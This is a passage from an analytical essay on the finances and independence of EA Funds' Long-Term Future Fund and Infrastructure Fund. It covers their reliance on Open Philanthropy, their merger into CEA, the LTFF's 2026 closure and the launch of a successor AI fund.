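The LTFF could have met its target by approving about a third of its applications. That rate is high but believable, since Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had reviewed a batch of AI safety applications before the August appeal and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. The LTFF's claimed funding gap therefore looks broadly real, though staff time might have become the next constraint if the money had arrived.

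To spend $800,000 a month, the EAIF would have had to approve more than four-fifths of everything it received. A few large applications from established organisations could change that, but the fund does not seem to have had enough good applications to spend so much. In the August appeal, Linch and Parikh said each fund received about 1,000 applications a year. The LTFF's count fits that fairly well, but the EAIF's works out at about 340 a year. The EAIF's target was based on past spending, which by late 2023 was a poor guide to how much applicants were requesting.

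Including the months before the match does not bring the EAIF up to its target. In the dated grant list published by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, grants from June and July 2023 total about $421,000, of which $233,000 went to an anonymous organisation for career advice and community building among British civil servants. The EAIF made grants more slowly during the match than just before it. From August to March it paid out about $120,000 a month, and the figure would rise only to about $160,000 even if every grant still awaiting payment dated from those months.

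Some of this was caution. In January, Barnes and colleagues wrote that many great projects were going unfunded or underfunded. Parikh added that over the previous three months the fund had moved towards grants it felt more confident about, mostly because money was short. A fund that cannot predict its income for the next six months has good reason to keep some money in reserve. But the EAIF's payout report listed reserves of about $2.3 million, enough for nearly thirteen months at the rate it had been recommending grants.

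The reserves kept growing after that. By late 2024, the EA Infrastructure Fund had $3.3 million available and expected to make about $1.4 million in grants over the whole year, according to its *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024). At the target spending rate it gave in August 2023, $1.4 million would have lasted less than two months. The fund had mostly waited for applications rather than looking for projects, and its bar for funding was higher than in earlier years. It said more money would not change its immediate decisions.

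## The funds' independence after the match, 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy had said in August 2023 that it might offer a second match after the first, but it does not seem to have done so. By April 2025, within fifteen months of the match's end, it was paying for none of EA Funds' grantmaking, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, so both funds' grants were paid for entirely by other donors. The post, about the merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), says this was not expected to change in the foreseeable future.

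In January 2025 Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $602,000 for operating expenses, mainly the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics. By Parikh's 2023 estimate of running costs, this would have covered most of a year. A donor who pays these salaries has much less influence over which projects get money than one who pays for the grants themselves, but the grants still cannot go out without the staff.

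### Who paid for grants

The LTFF had at least one regular backer that formed its opinion of the fund independently of Open Philanthropy. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, runs a Risks and Resilience Fund for donors who want its researchers to choose where their money goes. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* lists the LTFF among the funds it had relied on since 2023, which belonged to only two organisations. Giving What We Can's researchers had evaluated the LTFF themselves. Zabel had hoped for something close to this when she wrote that the match would amplify the judgement of outsiders.

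The EAIF had reserves to draw on. Its grants in the last quarter of 2024 included $93,000 towards the first paid chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia and $59,000 for six months of research and community building on extreme pain in humans, according to EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* page. The reserves did not last long, and on 3 May 2025 the fund posted an update titled "EAIF is now more funding constrained".

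In December 2023 the LTFF's grantmaking team also launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a new EA Funds brand that would support only work on catastrophic risks from AI. Donors worried about AI could give to it even if they didn't care about longtermism. It had no grants of its own to show at first, so ARM Fund's *Grants* page listed AI grants that the same team had recommended at the LTFF, including the money for Krueger's lab and $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability research organisation.

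The ARM Fund was still making grants in 2026, but it is unclear how much it raised or how many of its donors were new. It could widen the donor base without adding much variety to grant decisions, because the same managers who had rejected an applicant on the merits at the LTFF would evaluate that applicant at the ARM Fund.

### Zhang's case for an independent LTFF

In late 2024 Zhang argued that the LTFF was needed partly because other funders would not support certain work. Good Ventures had recently decided to leave some areas for reasons other than their expected impact, and had no plans to enter others, such as research on the moral status of digital minds. A well-funded LTFF could support some of this work. Zhang added that the fund accepted more reputational risk than most funders, and that it could support researchers who wanted to criticise AI companies. Those companies were already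 paying for a large share of technical safety research, and many other big funders had investments in them or close social ties to their leaders.

He put the money required at "well over $1M annually". A million dollars would pay about ten people $100,000 each for a year, which he thought was arguably the minimum for the fund to do its job. In August 2023 the LTFF had wanted to spend $1 million a month. A minimum and a target are not strictly comparable, but a fund near that minimum could rescue only a few good projects, not a whole field that Good Ventures had dropped.

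One commenter wondered whether the LTFF should leave early-career grants mostly to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. That would avoid duplication, but it would make the LTFF less independent by letting Open Philanthropy's choices define its scope. Zhang also had a practical reason to keep making early-career grants, since more than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications.

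He doubted that anyone would replace the fund soon. When he joined in January 2022, people were seriously discussing closing it and handing its main functions to another organisation. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements still did not exist.

### Two vacancies

Parikh, who was already running EA Funds, became interim chair of both funds after Daniel and Bergal left. In April 2025, EA Funds still had two full-time employees and an eight-figure turnover.

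He had expected the chairs to be hard to replace, and they were. In February 2026 Zach and Oscar wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* that both funds had been in "maintenance mode" while they waited for full-time leaders. Loïc Watine, who had become director of EA Funds that January, wrote in an April update that, as a result, some applicants had waited too long for decisions and the funds had put too little effort into fundraising. He thought part-time managers brought expertise and close knowledge of their fields, but that nobody could work out a strategy and win donors' trust in their spare time.

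Parikh's model was the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the four funds. Under a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, it raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. That is impressive, but it is one fund in a different cause, and Sarek had also hired a team. So this doesn't show how much a full-time chair alone would have helped the EAIF, whose purpose Parikh himself had found unclear.

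CEA advertised for a full-time head of the LTFF, with a US pay package of about $157,000. In *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*, CEA offered the successful candidate wide freedom to choose the fund's strategy, scope and even its new name. The LTFF never got a full-time head. In August 2026, on the day Parikh announced the LTFF's closure, Lowe Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduced a successor led by Lundin.

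### Back inside CEA

By then EA Funds was also no longer a separate organization. Its legal parent, Effective Ventures, was winding down, so EA Funds had to become an independent charity or join an existing one. Parikh and his co-authors judged that EA Funds was most likely to survive inside CEA, because it made legally complicated grants in many countries and had very little operational expertise of its own. It rejoined CEA on 1 July 2025, five years after leaving. In February 2026, CEA was itself still waiting to leave Effective Ventures.

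Under the terms of the merger, each fund's managers would continue to recommend grants, and CEA staff would review the recommendations, including for due diligence and legal compliance. Effective Ventures had previously run a similar review. Donations to a fund could go only to that fund's grants.

The merger was more awkward for the EAIF than for the LTFF, because CEA runs conferences, supports local groups and makes community-building grants, and the EAIF exists partly to fund others who do similar work. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that the merger could make it harder for projects that "compete" with CEA to get funding, and that they could not entirely eliminate bias in CEA's favour. They thought the gain in stability was worth it.

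CEA also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. In a November 2023 fundraising post, CEA's interim head, Ben West, reported that 80% of CEA's funding that year had come from a single Open Philanthropy team, which builds the field working on global catastrophic risks. CEA does not appear to have published a more recent figure. *Stewardship*, CEA's March 2025 strategy, listed CEA among the organisations that had never learned to raise money because they could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX. It aimed to change this, and called reliance on a single source of money a huge risk to the community.

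The merger brought back some indirect dependence, or at least made it harder to undo. Open Philanthropy used to pay EA Funds' running costs through grants that named EA Funds. After the merger, it was expected to pay them through its support for CEA, where they are a small part of the budget. CEA spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, including a combined $1.3 million for EA Funds and an Oxford office in the second half of the year. If Open Philanthropy cut its support for CEA for reasons unrelated to the funds, the staff who process the funds' grants could still lose their jobs.

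West described how such a donor can shape an organisation without giving orders. As far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had never asked CEA to stop an activity because it focused too little on catastrophic risks. But it had declined to fund some activities, and CEA then did them only if it found the money elsewhere.

CEA's chief operating officer, Anna Weldon, had previously directed internal operations at Open Philanthropy, but this link matters much less than having current Open Philanthropy employees chair the funds. Caleb and colleagues also expected Open Philanthropy's continued support to come with no restrictions on grantmaking. By 2026 Open Philanthropy had far less influence over individual grants than before the match, though the organisation running the funds would still have struggled without it.

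### Why the LTFF closed

Parikh announced the LTFF's closure on 11 August 2026, in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. By Lundin's count, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers had decided to step back, and they chose to close the fund instead of passing it on because they believed donors had trusted them personally.

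Speaking only for himself, Parikh explained that few others were making grants in AI safety when the fund began. By 2026, he said, several grantmakers had large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy work, and he was regularly advising new ones. Zhang had doubted in 2024 that replacements would emerge, but they were now doing so, at least in part.

The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh did not think a shortage of time to evaluate applications was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He was more concerned with noticing important things that everyone else had underrated, and he thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work.

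Watine had argued nearly the opposite four months earlier. The two views are partly compatible because a full-time head can answer applicants promptly and seek donations while part-time specialists judge the difficult cases. Watine also expected part-time managers to keep helping. But EA Funds built the new fund around a full-time team, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund's success will depend on whether that team can make good judgements in a field where it no longer works day to day.

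Parikh's last reason is the most relevant to the funds' independence. Many of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies or for work close to policy and advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for CEA and took up a disproportionate amount of time. He found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought CEA was making a reasonable trade-off, but he did not want to make it himself.

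Zhang had presented the LTFF's willingness to fund odd and controversial projects as one of its main advantages. Inside CEA, such projects had become harder to fund, for reasons that had little to do with Open Philanthropy's opinions. Parikh gave no example of a grant that CEA had blocked, and he wrote that most of what the LTFF funded was well within what CEA could do. But if he was ruling out ideas before they reached CEA's reviewers, a list of blocked grants would understate CEA's effect. Such a list would also have understated Open Philanthropy's earlier influence, when fund managers deferred to it without being told to.

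His account explains the managers' departure better than it explains the LTFF's disappearance. In February, Zach and Oscar already expected to relaunch the fund with a new name and scope, and the merger announcement had raised the possibility of renaming it in April 2025. Parikh agreed with changing the name because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and an entirely new team had not yet earned that reputation.

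### The last $3.7 million

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to start the new fund. They planned to distribute most of the $2.8 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just created.

The platform uses the S-Process, a method earlier programmes had used to give away more than $100 million. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away overall. Parikh expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million from funders including Jaan Tallinn, the ARM Fund, several anonymous donors and Dustin Moskovitz.

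The LTFF's last grants would therefore go out alongside money from Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Even if all $2.8 million went through the platform, it would make up only 11% to 19% of the round. The LTFF's managers kept the final say over their own share, so his participation did not give him control of it.

Cost-splitting brings back the fungibility that the 2023 match was designed to avoid. Suppose the LTFF brings $2 million to a round, another funder brings $4 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000. The LTFF pays $100,000 and the other funder pays $200,000. Without the LTFF, the other funder would have paid the full $300,000, so the LTFF's contribution frees $100,000 for that funder's next choice. The LTFF's money therefore makes the most difference on projects that no other funder in the round wants to support.

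Lightcone waived its fees, totalling 5%, on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the closure post approved of the waiver but thought personal ties were a bigger problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

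The new Transformative AI Fund mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, chiefly for new projects in AI safety and governance. It funds work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Lundin hopes to raise several times the seed money and expects far more philanthropy to come from fortunes made in AI, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Even a fraction of that money would make Moskovitz and Tuna much less dominant as donors. It would also make the field more reliant on people who own shares in AI companies, which is the conflict of interest that Zhang had wanted the LTFF to offset.

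The new fund has to build its reputation from scratch. Giving What We Can decided that its evaluation of the LTFF could not carry over to a different team, and it will not evaluate the new fund until early 2027. Lundin promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. The first report did not seem to have appeared by early December.

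### The EAIF in 2026

The EAIF stayed open but still had no permanent head. Watine's April announcement gave applicants until the 22nd, but CEA's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* was still inviting applications until 10 August. CEA does not seem to have announced an appointment since.

The person hired will also oversee CEA's separately funded Community Building Grants. Watine saw this as a natural fit because both the EAIF and the grants programme support effective altruism groups. He also wrote that part of the EAIF's value lies in funding work that CEA would not prioritise. One person will now have to serve both purposes while reporting to CEA's management, and applicants whose projects compete with CEA's own will have reason to wonder which projects take priority.

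Donors have little recent material for judging the fund. Its website lists some individual grants from late 2024, but the latest payout report there is from the second quarter of that year and covers the months of the match.
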